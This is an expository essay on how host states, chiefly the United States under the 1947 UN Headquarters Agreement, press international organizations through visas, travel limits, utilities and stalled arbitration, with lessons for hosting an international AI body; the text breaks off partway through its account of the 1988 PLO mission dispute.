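# Host-Country Leverage over International Organizations, and What It Would Mean for an International AI Body

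## What a host state controls and what a headquarters agreement promises

An international organization, such as the United Nations, is a body that states create by treaty and that has a legal personality separate from its members, so it can sign contracts, own property and sue in its own name. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) contains a slightly wider definition, used by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law. Under it, the founding instrument need not be a treaty so long as international law governs it, and the members may include bodies other than states. International organizations have no territory, so each has its offices and staff inside some state, which lawyers call the host state (UN documents say "host country").

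The host government controls the border, the police, the electricity supply, the telephone lines and the courts around the organization's building, and it can use any of them to pressure the organization. To limit that pressure, an organization and its host usually sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that defines the organization's rights on the host's territory.

Most experience with headquarters agreements comes from organizations that mainly need offices and meeting rooms. An international AI body that trained its own models would also need compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. Its most valuable possession would probably be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. The chips and at least one copy of the weights would have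 to be on some state's territory.

### What stays in the host's hands

The UN's headquarters in New York shows how much an international organization depends on its host. In June 1947, the UN signed a Headquarters Agreement with the United States (United Nations, 1947) that gives it control over a strip of Manhattan between First Avenue and the Franklin D. Roosevelt Drive, from 42nd to 48th Street. American authorities retain control over nearly everything outside the strip and a surprising amount inside it.

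People must enter the United States to reach the UN headquarters district, so the agreement has visa clauses for delegates, UN officials and several other groups. The United States otherwise keeps "full control and authority" over the entry of persons or property, including equipment, subject to the UN's general treaty on immunities.

American police guard the boundary of the UN headquarters district and must use due diligence to keep crowds and nearby disturbances from disrupting its work. They also send officers inside if the Secretary-General asks. The UN may expel someone who breaks its rules, but that person can be punished or detained only under American law.

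The UN's headquarters district gets its electricity, water, gas, post and telephone service from outside. Under section 17, American authorities must use "the powers which they possess" to have the district supplied on equitable terms. If a service fails or seems about to fail, they must treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to the similar needs of essential US government agencies. This gives the UN equal priority in a shortage that the host itself manages, but doesn't guarantee supply. Where a private company runs the service, the promise seems to reach only as far as the authorities' power over that company. The UN gives passes to city and state workers so that they can repair the pipes and cables under its land. It must also agree on frequencies with US agencies, among others, for any radio service of its own.

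Federal, state and local law applies in the district, and American courts have jurisdiction over what happens there, except where the agreement or the UN's general treaty provides otherwise. For example, an American court would hear the case if one visitor robbed another in the lobby.

Events in East Jerusalem show what can happen when the government in control of a territory stops cooperating. In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. As a result, the agency's East Jerusalem office closed and its international staff could no longer enter the Occupied Palestinian Territory, according to an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (United Nations, 2025). (An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body and is not normally binding.) About 12,000 locally recruited staff kept working. The Court treated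 Israel as an occupying power and a UN member, not as a host by agreement, but every host can also pass laws and control its borders.

### Why organizations get special protection

The usual justification for giving international organizations legal protection is independence. In 1945 a committee of the International Labour Organization wrote that international institutions need a status protecting them against "control or interference by any one government". Pajuste quotes this passage in *The Evolution of the Concept of Immunity of International Organisations* and also appeals to equality between members. Without protection, the host would have more influence than the other members simply because the organization was on its territory, and they would not accept that.

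States saw the problem early. The European Commission of the Danube, a river authority dating from the 1856 Treaty of Paris, obtained "neutrality" for its works and staff in 1865, and the 1878 Treaty of Berlin provided that it would act "in complete independence of the territorial authorities". But not every early organization had such protection. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, at first had none. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, began with diplomatic privileges for its officials and inviolable property, but no immunity for the League itself. Its host, Switzerland, did not accept until 1926 that nobody could sue the League in Swiss courts without the League's consent, according to August Reinisch's report to the International Law Commission (United Nations, 2025).

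Diplomatic status fits international organizations badly, although it was a convenient model because every foreign ministry already understood it. Pajuste cites the lawyer Wilfred Jenks, who observed in 1961 that respect for diplomats rests on reciprocity and fear of retaliation. A government that mistreats a foreign embassy puts its own embassy in that country at risk. An organization has no territory on which to retaliate, so its protection depends much more on what the treaties say and on whether other states will defend them.

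The founders of the UN chose a different standard, which lawyers call functional necessity. Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the organization the privileges and immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes, and gives its officials those they need to do their work independently. In 1946 the U.S. State Department took the position that this did not require diplomatic status. On the reading in Bekker (1994), *The Legal Position of Intergovernmental Organizations*, the standard also limits an organization to what its functions strictly require. Its protection therefore depends largely on the job its founding treaty assigns. A body with a treaty mandate to train AI models could claim protection for the machines that do the training, while a body with a mandate to write standards would have a much weaker claim for a data centre.

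The Charter also requires every member, host or not, to give the UN "every assistance" in the action it takes. In its 2025 opinion, the Court tied this duty to the organization's effective functioning and the independence of its personnel.

### How the layers of law fit together

The protection comes in layers. The founding treaty is at the top and usually states the principle in a sentence or two. A treaty among the members may then spell the principle out. The UN's is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, known as the General Convention. It has 162 parties among the UN's 193 members, according to UNCITRAL's *Advisory Centre as a related organization of the United Nations* (2025), a paper from the UN's commission on trade law. A parallel convention covers specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization. The next layer is the headquarters agreement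 with one particular host. National law is the last layer, and it is decisive in some countries because their courts apply a treaty only once a statute has made it part of domestic law.

The General Convention gives the UN inviolability and immunity from legal process. Inviolability means that host officials may not enter the organization's premises, or search or seize protected items, without its consent. It also covers the UN's archives, meaning its documents and records, wherever they are. Immunity from legal process protects the organization from being sued and from having its property seized under a court order. The UN can waive this immunity in a particular case, but a waiver never covers the seizure of property to enforce a judgment. Reinisch's report for the United Nations distinguishes such immunities, which exempt an organization from a state's power to administer, judge and enforce,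 from privileges, which exempt it from the substance of a law, such as a tax law.

Domestic law and treaties can give international organizations different levels of protection. The U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations* grants organizations the same immunity from suit that foreign governments enjoy, while the General Convention protects the UN from "every form of legal process". If an organization had only the statute to rely on, American law on foreign states would determine how far it was protected.

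UNCITRAL's paper shows how a statute, a host agreement and other treaties can together protect a new body. States are setting up an advisory centre on investment disputes, and its statute already grants it inviolable archives, tax exemption and the immunity its functions require. The statute does not expressly make the premises inviolable, and it does not mention visas for people attending proceedings. The paper suggests filling such gaps with a reference to the General Convention in the statute, a separate agreement on immunities, or detailed terms in the host agreement, which could promise treatment no worse than any other organization in that country receives. None of this would bind a state that is not a member of the centre, so work there might need a further treaty.

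Organizations that lack a layer of legal protection run into trouble. The Arab Monetary Fund had no treaty with the United Kingdom when it went to the English courts to recover money that it accused its former director general of embezzling. It had to go through three levels of court before the House of Lords accepted, in 1991, that the Fund existed as a legal person. The International Organization for Migration relies on separate deals with individual states, and its protection varies widely across its 175 members. The International Labour Organization has reported visa refusals, searches of meeting papers, customs demands and even arrests where it lacked secure immunity (Gray and Hulvey 2021, *Extending Autonomy*).

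Lawyers disagree about whether custom, the unwritten part of international law, gives an international organization any immunity without a treaty. In May 2026 the International Law Commission's drafting committee agreed on a guideline that the immunity of international organizations "is to be respected". Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, describes the phrase as a compromise between members who wanted "shall" and those who wanted "should". The committee left the question of custom to the commentary. A new organization would be unwise to count on custom and should get its protection in writing.

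### The New York agreement, part by part

The 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States has nine articles. The first defines terms, and the other eight cover the following subjects.

- Article II places the seat in the headquarters district and obliges American authorities to make sure that nobody dispossesses the UN of its property there.
- Article III puts the district under UN control and makes it inviolable. It also lets the UN make regulations that displace conflicting American law inside the district, and in a dispute the UN's regulation stands until the dispute is settled.
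- Article IV deals with travel to and from the district, including visas.
- Article V gives the members' resident representatives the privileges of diplomats.
- Article VI covers police protection.
- Article VII covers electricity and other public services.
- Article VIII sends disputes that negotiation cannot settle to three arbitrators.
- Article IX collects rules on land, on removal of the seat and on interpretation.

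Under the agreement, the federal government is ultimately responsible for what state and local authorities have to do, and it cannot excuse a failure by blaming the city or New York State.

Section 26 sets out how the headquarters agreement relates to the General Convention. Where both texts deal with the same subject, both apply and neither narrows the other. For example, the Convention makes UN premises inviolable, and the agreement adds that officers may enter with the Secretary-General's consent and that the UN must not let the district become a refuge for people avoiding arrest. These rules do not contradict each other, so all of them apply. The headquarters agreement prevails only in a case of "absolute conflict", where it would be impossible to give effect to both texts. The terms agreed with the host would matter a great deal to a new organization that copied this clause, because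 a concession that flatly contradicted the general treaty would override it.

Section 27 also requires the agreement to be interpreted in light of its primary purpose, which is to enable the UN at its American headquarters "fully and efficiently to discharge its responsibilities and fulfill its purposes". This favours the organization where the wording is doubtful. It does less to settle who decides, because the host's own officials interpret the text first and act on their reading, and arbitrators become involved only later, if at all.

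The United States cannot easily end the agreement. The treaty lapses only if the UN's seat leaves the country, which only the UN can decide, and the text has no clause allowing the United States to withdraw. Gray and Hulvey, however, argue that governments like bilateral agreements partly because they can revoke them easily, sometimes through a clause that lets the executive do so at any time. How easily a host can revoke an agreement therefore depends on the drafting, and a future AI body would have to negotiate for terms as firm as the UN's.

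### What a host gains, and how it can press

Gray and Hulvey list travel and status among the benefits of hosting. Their example is the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which signs agreements with other countries to bring them hearings that would otherwise take place elsewhere and to raise their profile as places to arbitrate. Hosts also gain the influence that worried the other members. These benefits give the organization some bargaining power, since a host that drives it away loses them.

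A host state can put pressure on an organization by refusing visas or issuing them too late. If the organization complains, the host can decline to arbitrate, or prolong the dispute until the meeting that the visas were for is over. It can breach the inviolability of the premises by sending in officers or seizing what is there. It can also act lawfully, by applying the ordinary rules that still cover an immune organization and the companies and people it depends on. Each of these methods works better when moving elsewhere is slow and expensive. Moving an AI body would be even slower and more expensive, and the host would control the power supply, the chips and the building that held the model weights.

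## How a host decides who can attend

Refusing a visa is probably the easiest way for a host state to put pressure on an international organization. The host needs no police or new law, and it can stop a delegate before they leave home. The negotiators of the 1947 UN Headquarters Agreement anticipated this problem in sections 11 to 13. The United States has still refused or delayed visas under presidents of both parties, and it has a legal argument for doing so.

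### Who has a right to reach the headquarters

Section 11 forbids federal, state and local authorities to impose "any impediments" on travel to or from the headquarters district by the following people:

- representatives of UN members, officials of the UN and its specialized agencies, and the families of both
- experts performing missions for the UN or an agency
- journalists whom the UN has accredited after consulting the United States
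- representatives of non-governmental organizations that the UN recognizes for consultation
- anyone else whom the UN or an agency invites to the district on official business.

The UN decides whom to invite, and the host has no vote. The clause on invited persons covers, for example, Palestinian delegates, who represent an observer rather than a member.

Under section 12, these rights hold "irrespective of the relations" between a person's government and the United States. A delegate from a country at war with the United States therefore has the same claim as a delegate from Canada. Under section 13(a), the United States may not use its rules on the entry of foreigners to interfere with the travel that section 11 protects. It must also grant any visas it requires free of charge and "as promptly as possible", though the agreement sets no deadline.

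The host may still ask for reasonable evidence that a traveller belongs to one of the protected groups, and it may apply reasonable quarantine and health rules. Section 13(d) leaves the United States in control of entry, except as provided in the earlier parts of section 13 and in the General Convention. On a plain reading, that control covers tourists, contractors and a delegate's holiday in Florida, but not a delegate's trip to a meeting.

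The General Convention also exempts members' representatives and UN officials from immigration restrictions. It does not exempt experts on mission, and provides only that states deal quickly with their visa applications if they carry a UN certificate. An expert's right to enter the United States therefore depends almost entirely on the headquarters agreement.

### The American case for refusing

Congress approved the headquarters agreement in August 1947 by a joint resolution, Public Law 80-357, and added a reservation in section 6. Under the reservation, nothing in the agreement weakens "the right of the United States to safeguard its own security" and to control completely the entry of foreigners into American territory other than the headquarters district, its immediate vicinity and the areas people must cross to get there. American governments have treated the security clause as a separate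 right to refuse anyone they consider dangerous, including delegates. They used it as early as 1953 against representatives of non-governmental organizations.

Later statutes built on the reservation. American immigration law exempts resident representatives to the UN from most grounds for refusing a visa, but keeps the grounds on espionage, terrorism and serious harm to foreign policy. In 1990 Congress instructed the president to keep out any UN representative who had spied on the United States or its allies and who might threaten national security. In April 2014, Public Law 113-100 extended this instruction to representatives who had engaged in terrorist activity. George H. W. Bush and Barack Obama signed the 1990 and 2014 laws, but said they would treat them as advisory where the laws limited the president's constitutional power to decide which ambassadors to receive. The Middle East Peace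 Commitments Act of 2002 also provides for denying visas to Palestinian officials if their organizations break commitments made in the peace process.

The United States also relies on past practice. It has refused visas on security grounds for about seventy years, and no tribunal has ruled against these refusals.

The worry about espionage is reasonable. In March 2023 the American representative said Russian visas were delayed because Russia used diplomatic visas as cover for spies, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (2023). He said Russia had applied for far more visas than any other country and had again nominated people the United States had already refused. Other hosts have had similar trouble. He noted that the Netherlands had expelled 17 Russian intelligence officers, three of them accredited to the Organisation for the Prohibition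 of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Austria confirmed that it had expelled two Russian diplomats accredited to the UN in Vienna.

### Testing the two readings on the text

The UN's lawyers reject the security exception. In 1988 the UN Legal Counsel, the organization's chief lawyer, told the Host Country Committee that the people listed in section 11 have "an unrestricted right" to enter the United States to reach the headquarters. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (2020) records that Iran quoted this statement to the committee that year.

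The UN has the better argument on the wording of the agreement. Sections 11 to 13 contain exceptions for health, for proof of status and for people who abuse their residence, but none for security, which suggests that the negotiators did not intend one. The General Convention's exemption from immigration restrictions also supports the UN's reading for delegates and officials, and section 13(d) expressly preserves that exemption.

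Section 6 of the joint resolution is harder to interpret, because either reading leaves some of its words with almost no effect. If the exception for the headquarters district and the route to it doesn't limit the security right, the exception achieves very little, because the United States could refuse any delegate by calling the refusal a security measure. If the exception applies to the whole sentence, Congress had little reason to mention security separately from the control of entry.

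Even if the American reading of section 6 is correct, the section is part of an American statute, not the agreement that both parties signed, and a state generally can't use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty. The best American answer is that the UN could have objected before it was bound, because Congress passed the resolution in August 1947 and the General Assembly approved the agreement only at the end of October. The UN can reply that the Assembly approved only the text of the agreement. The practice since then also helps the United States less than it seems to, because the UN's lawyers have contested the exception, and silence would be much better evidence of consent.

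Even if the security exception is valid, the United States would need a security reason to use it. It could exclude a suspected spy or bomber, but it would find it much harder to justify excluding a head of government whose policies it disliked, and section 12 rules out bad relations as an excuse. This limit has become more important because the stated grounds for several recent refusals were mostly political.

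### Refusals and the reasons given

In November 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who wanted to address the UN General Assembly. Shultz cited terrorism, saying that parts of the PLO had attacked Americans and that Arafat knew of such acts and condoned them. He based the refusal more on Arafat's record than on anything Arafat might do in Manhattan. The United States had let Arafat in to address the Assembly in 1974. This time the Assembly went to Geneva to hear him (Bociurkiw 2026, *The Great UN Guest-List Purge*).

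In the next prominent case, Iran chose Hamid Aboutalebi in 2014 as its permanent representative to the UN, a post based in New York. He had links to the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, though he said he had only worked for them as a translator and negotiator. The White House announced on 11 April that it would not give him a visa, and a week later Obama signed the amendment on terrorist activity. Iran eventually appointed someone else. An ambassador to Washington needs the American government's consent, but section 15 of the headquarters agreement gives diplomatic status to "every person designated by a Member" as its principal representative at the UN. It requires American agreement only for certain junior staff. Refusing Aboutalebi a visa in effect gave the United States a veto that section 15 had not given it.

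The United States gave the committee no public reason for its decision on a visa for Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif. Iran had applied on 20 December 2019 for him to attend a Security Council meeting on 9 January 2020. The American representative said that visa records were confidential and that he couldn't discuss individual cases. According to the United Nations report, Iran said that the United States had sent its answer to the UN Secretariat and not to the Iranian mission. Confidentiality may protect applicants, but it also prevents other members from telling a security decision from a political one.

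The Palestinian refusals are better documented because the State Department announced them. On 29 August 2025 it said it would deny and revoke the visas of Palestinian officials before that year's Assembly, where President Mahmoud Abbas expected to speak. The same day, the Palestinian observer wrote to the chair of the Host Country Committee asking for help (Mansour 2025, *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Permanent Observer*). Abbas addressed the Assembly by video.

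The State Department again refused visas to the Palestinian delegation on 16 September 2026. Its stated grounds included the Palestinian Authority's legal action against Israel at two international courts and its payments to the families of prisoners convicted of attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026). The department's statement did not name Abbas, but a source confirmed that it covered him, according to AFP's *US again denies Palestinian leader Abbas visa to attend UN assembly* (2026). The payments have some connection with security, but the court cases have almost none, and one of the two courts, the International Court of Justice, is itself part of the UN. Based on the stated grounds, this looks like the sort of refusal that section 12 is meant to prevent.

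Two cases from May 2026 show how hard it can be to establish that a host refused someone entry. China had called a Security Council debate on the UN Charter for 26 May. Russia's ambassador told the Council that the United States had not granted a visa to Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov, and American officials did not respond to questions about him, according to Reuters' *Russia says US did not grant visa for official* (2026). Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi was also absent. A UN diplomat said the United States had apparently refused him, while Iran blamed "overall circumstances" as well as visa procedures. A State Department official replied that Washington had not prevented him from travelling. PassBlue's *US Blocks Iranian and Russian VIPs From Participating in Security Council Debate* treats both cases as refusals. That is probably right for Alimov, since Russia gave a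 specific account and nobody contradicted it, but the evidence on Araghchi is too mixed to say.

In September 2026, Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who leads the country's ruling council, postponed his trip to New York because he had no visa, though his government had received no official refusal. Sudanese and other sources linked the visa to an American-backed ceasefire plan that Sudan had resisted (Psaledakis, Eltahir and colleagues, 2026, *US ties Sudanese army leader's UN visa to ceasefire plan, sources say*). The UN Secretariat raised the matter with American authorities (Massoud, 2026, *Sudan's Al Burhan not granted US visa to attend UN*). Burhan never arrived, and by the end of the month allAfrica's *The U.S. Draws a Line On Sudan* (2026) described the visa as rejected. If the sources are right, the United States used its position as host to bargain over a war, a purpose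 unrelated to New York's security.

The United States can also admit a leader and refuse the people who travel with him. In September 2026, Iranian state media said the United States had refused visas to members of President Masoud Pezeshkian's delegation, including his communications team, according to AFP's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026). Pezeshkian himself was due to attend. Bociurkiw's newsletter reports that Uganda, which normally sends 30 to 50 officials, came with five, led by its vice president. The newsletter links the small delegation to American visa refusals but gives no official reason for them. This report is weaker evidence than the Palestinian announcement, but if it is accurate, visa refusals have spread well beyond governments that the United States treats as enemies.

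### Visas that come too late

A delay can keep someone out of a meeting as effectively as a refusal, without the host having to defend a refusal. "As promptly as possible" sets no fixed deadline, so an official can nearly always say, sometimes truthfully, that the application arrived late, a form was missing or security checks were still under way.

According to figures Russia gave the Host Country Committee in 2023, 37 members of its mission and 49 relatives were waiting for new visas in March, and the average wait was nearly five months. By June, 36 members and 59 relatives were waiting, and 15 of these people had waited for more than a year. Almost 50 newly appointed staff were waiting to enter the country for the first time. Venezuela said in June that, of the nine visas it had requested for recent meetings, the United States had granted three, rejected one without explanation, and not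 answered the other five requests.

In March 2023, the American representative said that almost all of nearly 200 Russian applicants had received visas in time for the previous autumn's Assembly, and that the United States had renewed most of the Russian visas requested in 2022. Many delegations later welcomed American progress on visas, according to the United Nations' *Taking Up Report, Sixth Committee Speakers Welcome Host Country’s Progress Issuing Visas*.

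These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. For the Assembly session that began in 2019, Russia said 18 of its representatives had not received visas, and the United States said it had issued more than 160. If both are right, about one Russian applicant in ten failed to get a visa. That rate is fairly low, but the host chose who went without, and the rate doesn't show whether they were drivers or the only specialists on the subject under discussion.

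A host and a member state sometimes disagree about whether a visa was denied at all. Russia reported in 2023 that the United States had denied a visa to its deputy labour minister for a meeting of the Commission for Social Development. The American representative said that two visas had been ready a couple of days after the meeting began, but that Russia had withdrawn the applications without collecting them. He also said that the United States had contacted the Russian mission weeks before some meetings to ask for early applications.

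Delay also affects people who are already in New York. Iran's diplomats get single-entry visas, so anyone who leaves must apply again to return. Iran told the committee in 2020 that one diplomat had waited nine months for a visa that would let him visit his sick mother and come back to work. New applicants from Iran have to collect their visas in Vienna, because the United States has no embassy in Tehran.

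### Travel limits and expulsions

The United States also limits where some delegates may go after they arrive. In 2020 Cuba said that its diplomats and their families could not leave Manhattan. Iran complained that diplomats living in Westchester County, north of New York City, had been forced to move. During the Assembly's high-level week in 2025, Iran's visiting delegation had to stay within a radius of less than half a mile, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 October 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025).

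The American position is much stronger on travel restrictions than on visas. Section 11 protects transit to and from the headquarters district, and a delegate who may travel only between the airport, a hotel and the UN still has that transit. Section 13(e) also mentions visas valid only for the district, its immediate vicinity and the journey there. Resident diplomats have a better claim to travel freely than visitors do, because their diplomatic status normally includes freedom of movement, subject to security zones. At a UN meeting in November 2026, the American representative again said that her government retained authority over travel restrictions, according to News Made Clear's *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of UN press coverage.

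Confining delegates to a small area can still interfere with their work. Much of a UN session's business happens at other countries' missions, at receptions and in hotels. Iran said the restrictions had made its diplomats miss formal and informal events.

Expulsion has a clearer basis in the agreement. Under section 13(b), the United States may not make anyone leave because of what they did in their official capacity. It may apply its residence laws to a person who abuses the privilege of residence through other activities, but the secretary of state must approve the proceedings after consulting the member concerned. Diplomats are entitled to the customary procedure for removing envoys. The United States expelled two members of Cuba's mission in September 2019, accusing them of influence operations, and twelve members of Russia's mission in early 2022, accusing them of espionage. Cuba called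 the 2019 expulsions unjustified. Spying clearly falls outside a delegate's official capacity, so these disputes are about what the person did, and the host usually holds the evidence and keeps it secret.

PassBlue reported in 2026 that the United States had threatened to withdraw the visas of Palestinian diplomats based at the UN unless their head of mission, Riyad Mansour, gave up his candidacy for a vice-presidency of the General Assembly. This threat is much harder to fit into section 13(b), because standing for a post in the Assembly is clearly an official activity for a diplomat.

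### What a resident mission can still do

Most members keep a permanent mission in New York whose diplomats already have visas, so a member whose minister is refused can usually still speak and, if it has a vote, cast it. When the United States refused Abbas in 2026, accredited Palestinian diplomats could still represent their side at the high-level meeting. Russia's ambassador was in the Security Council chamber and complained about Alimov's absence.

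The member does lose private meetings. Araghchi was due to meet the Secretary-General on the day of the Council debate, but the meeting did not take place. A government that relies on its mission also becomes more exposed to slow visa renewals and expulsions, which reduce the staff who can stand in for absent visitors.

### Why experts are harder to replace than ministers

A minister usually comes to deliver a statement, which an ambassador can read out instead. An expert comes to answer unexpected questions, check technical claims and argue over details of wording. A small mission may have nobody who can do this, and even a large one will have only a few for any given subject.

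Russia said in 2020 that the UN had to postpone an organizational meeting of the Disarmament Commission because one arms-control official, Konstantin Vorontsov, had no US visa. In 2023 it reported missing or depleted delegations at UN meetings on the continental shelf, information technology security and equipment for peacekeepers. The American representative answered that the United States had issued all the visas for the equipment meeting and all but two for the one on information technology. The head of Russia's delegation to a forum on indigenous issues got his visa after the forum had opened and arrived for the second week, when he could no longer speak.

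Permanent staff matter even more. Russia named two of its nationals who had waited years for visas connected with jobs at the UN Secretariat, and described such cases as American interference in the Secretary-General's choice of staff. The description is fair in one respect, because an organization that can hire only the people its host admits has given the host a veto over recruitment, whatever independence its treaty provides.

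A host's control over visas would affect an international AI body more than it affects the UN. The body's engineers and safety researchers would need to work with its models, and for security it might keep the most capable ones on machines with no outside connection. Staff could then not do the most important work remotely. If the host refused visas to specialists from one member state, that member would have to trust other countries' experts about a system it had helped pay for.

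The host's security argument would also be more convincing. The people best able to inspect model weights are often those best able to steal them, and a host could honestly fear that a visiting expert worked for a foreign intelligence service. The host could therefore most easily justify refusing the experts whose absence would do the most harm. The General Convention's exemption from immigration restrictions does not cover experts on mission, so copying it would not solve the problem. An AI body's host agreement would need to give these experts a right of entry, set a deadline for issuing their visas, and establish a way to examine any security objection before the meeting starts.

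## What happens when the United Nations complains

A complaint about the United States as host can take two routes. Member states bring complaints to a committee every year, and the General Assembly then passes a resolution asking the host to do better. The Secretary-General can also demand arbitration under section 21 of the UN Headquarters Agreement. The one well-known attempt came in 1988, after an American law ordered the PLO to close its UN office in New York, but the arbitrators never met.

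### From a complaint to a resolution

A mission waiting for a minister's visa usually first contacts the Host Country Section of the American mission, whose staff handle other delegations' practical problems. At the General Assembly's 2023 debate on host issues, the American representative urged missions to contact this office as early as possible, according to the United Nations. If the office doesn't resolve the problem, the mission can go to the Host Country Committee, which the Assembly created in December 1971 by resolution 2819 (XXVI).

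The United States sits on the committee that hears complaints about it. In 2010 the committee's 19 members included Russia, China, Cuba, France and the United Kingdom, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. Iran and Venezuela, which complain often, were not members, but any delegation can take part as an observer.

The committee can advise the host and make recommendations, but it can't order anything. It works by consensus, so it can adopt a recommendation only if the United States accepts it. Cuba's delegate complained in 2023 that this makes the United States a judge in its own case. The complaint was reasonable, although a majority vote might only produce a harsher text that the host could ignore just as easily.

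Each autumn the committee writes a report. One chapter summarises what the missions said and how the United States replied, and another contains the agreed recommendations. The committee does not decide whose account of a visa dispute is true. For example, its report on the 2023 disagreement over the Russian deputy labour minister's visa recorded both accounts and made no finding.

Most of the bargaining is over the recommendations. According to Michail (2025), *Statement by the Chair of the Committee on Relations*, the 2025 talks took more than three weeks, overran their deadline and finished three days before the committee adopted its report on 24 October. Maria Michail, Cyprus's ambassador and the committee's chair, called the report the best outcome achievable in the circumstances.

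The report then goes to the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, which includes every member state. According to the United Nations, the committee debated the 2025 report on 7 November and approved a draft resolution without a vote on 21 November. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/172 on 15 December. That was more than fifteen weeks after the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to Palestinian officials. The meeting they wanted to attend had ended in September.

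The Host Country Committee can meet at short notice in an emergency. But during the Assembly's session, when ministers most need visas, it gets meeting services only if they are available.

### What the newest resolutions and debates contain

In resolution 80/172, the Assembly said it was seriously worried about refusals and delays in several visa cases. It also said that a smaller share of applicants was going without visas, but gave no figure, according to News Made Clear. The Assembly had reported the same improvement in its 2023 and 2024 resolutions, and it did so again in 2025 after the United States had kept out an entire visiting delegation.

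These resolutions change slowly. In 2023 the Assembly asked the host to solve problems "preferably through negotiations". In 2024 it dropped that phrase and asked the host to solve them quickly. It also added a reference to a high-ranking official who had not received a visa for that year's general debate, but did not name the official or the country. The Assembly uses terms like "a Member State" or "certain missions", which probably makes consensus easier, but outsiders cannot tell whether a particular problem was ever fixed.

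In its strongest paragraph, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to give "the most serious consideration" to section 21, which concerns arbitration, and to take any appropriate steps under it, because serious issues remain unresolved after a reasonable time. The request had the same wording in 2023 and 2024. Michail (2024), in *Statement by the Chair of the Committee on Relations*, quoted it among the recommendations members had agreed by consensus. The United States has thus accepted a request to consider arbitration against itself, presumably because the wording leaves the Secretary-General free to do nothing.

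The range of countries taking part in the debate seems to be widening. In November 2025, Norway spoke for the Nordic countries, and South Africa and Colombia also spoke. None of them appears in the UN's account of the 2023 debate.

The latest complaints followed the visa refusals of September 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said he deeply regretted the American decision on the Palestinian delegation and urged the United States to issue visas to all delegations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief regrets U.S. denial of visas to Palestinian officials* (2026). The Assembly had already voted to let President Mahmoud Abbas speak by video. In *UNGA81/Palestine*, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) asked the United States to reconsider, citing its obligations as host.

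The Sixth Committee took up the subject on 6 November 2026. News Made Clear reports that the Palestinian observer complained of a second year of refusals. Sudan's representative said the head of its ruling council could not deliver the country's statement because the United States had denied him a visa. Malaysia's representative said the host's duties should not depend on its relations with the country concerned. The American representative replied that her government took the headquarters agreement seriously and that missions with concerns should contact the US mission. Her reported remarks did not address either the Palestinian or the Sudanese case.

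### Which complaints the United States settles

The United States has mostly given way on administrative matters. In 2023 it eased travel limits on two missions and let UN staff of certain nationalities use more ports of entry. It also shortened visa processing for some missions. Singapore's delegate noted that year that several Russian officials had received visas after American and Russian representatives met. Even Venezuela, speaking for a group of governments critical of Washington, said the committee had dealt effectively with headquarters security.

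The same complaints return every year about refused and late visas, single-entry visas, travel limits, airport screening of diplomats, restrictions on mission property and access to banks. Some continue after the United States makes a partial concession. In 2020, Cuba's diplomats could not leave Manhattan. By 2023 they could travel within 25 miles of Columbus Circle, but Cuba still called the limit discriminatory. Problems can also persist without involving security or high politics. Parking for diplomatic cars, for example, is still on the committee's agenda.

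Venezuela's delegate said it was no coincidence that the unresolved problems affected governments with known differences with the United States. This seems broadly right. The American representative said in the same debate that her government had issued 99 per cent of the visas requested for the Assembly's high-level week, so most members have little reason to press the issue. The committee is useful when officials have made a mistake or moved slowly, but it has much less effect when the host has refused someone on purpose.

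### How section 21 is supposed to work

Section 21 covers any dispute between the UN and the United States about the interpretation or application of the headquarters agreement. A member state can't start the procedure, even if the dispute is about its own minister. The two sides must first try to settle it by negotiation or another method they agree on. If they fail, three arbitrators make a final decision. The Secretary-General names one, the US secretary of state names another, and those two choose the third. If they can't agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses.

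Under section 21(b), either side may also ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the Court on a legal question that comes up during the arbitration. The arbitrators can issue an interim decision, which both sides must follow until the opinion arrives. The arbitrators still make the final decision, but they must have "regard to" the opinion.

The clause has a serious gap because nobody can choose the American arbitrator if the United States refuses to. The Court's president may choose only the third arbitrator, if the first two disagree. The Court considered a similar clause in 1950, after Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania refused to name members to commissions set up under their peace treaties. It advised that the official who could appoint the third member could not do so while a party's own seat was empty. On that reasoning, the United States could probably stop a section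 21 tribunal from forming by not naming its arbitrator. An AI body's host agreement could close the gap by having an outside authority fill any seat still empty after, say, thirty days.

### The 1988 dispute over the PLO's mission

The PLO became a UN observer in 1974 and opened a mission on East 65th Street in Manhattan, outside the headquarters district. In December 1987 Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which made it illegal to maintain any PLO office in the United States or to spend the PLO's money to further its interests there. President Ronald Reagan signed it on 22 December, and it was due to take effect 90 days later.

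The State Department agreed with the UN that closing the mission would violate the headquarters agreement, and the secretary of state had said so. On 5 January 1988 an American diplomat told Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar that implementing the act would violate American obligations and that the administration would consult Congress. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion Concerning the Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate* (1988) sets out this correspondence at length.

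Pérez de Cuéllar wanted an assurance that the mission could stay but did not get one. On 14 January he declared a dispute and invoked section 21. American officials would discuss the practicalities of an arbitration, such as cost, location and languages, but only informally. On 11 February the UN told them whom it had chosen as its arbitrator, but the United States did not name one.

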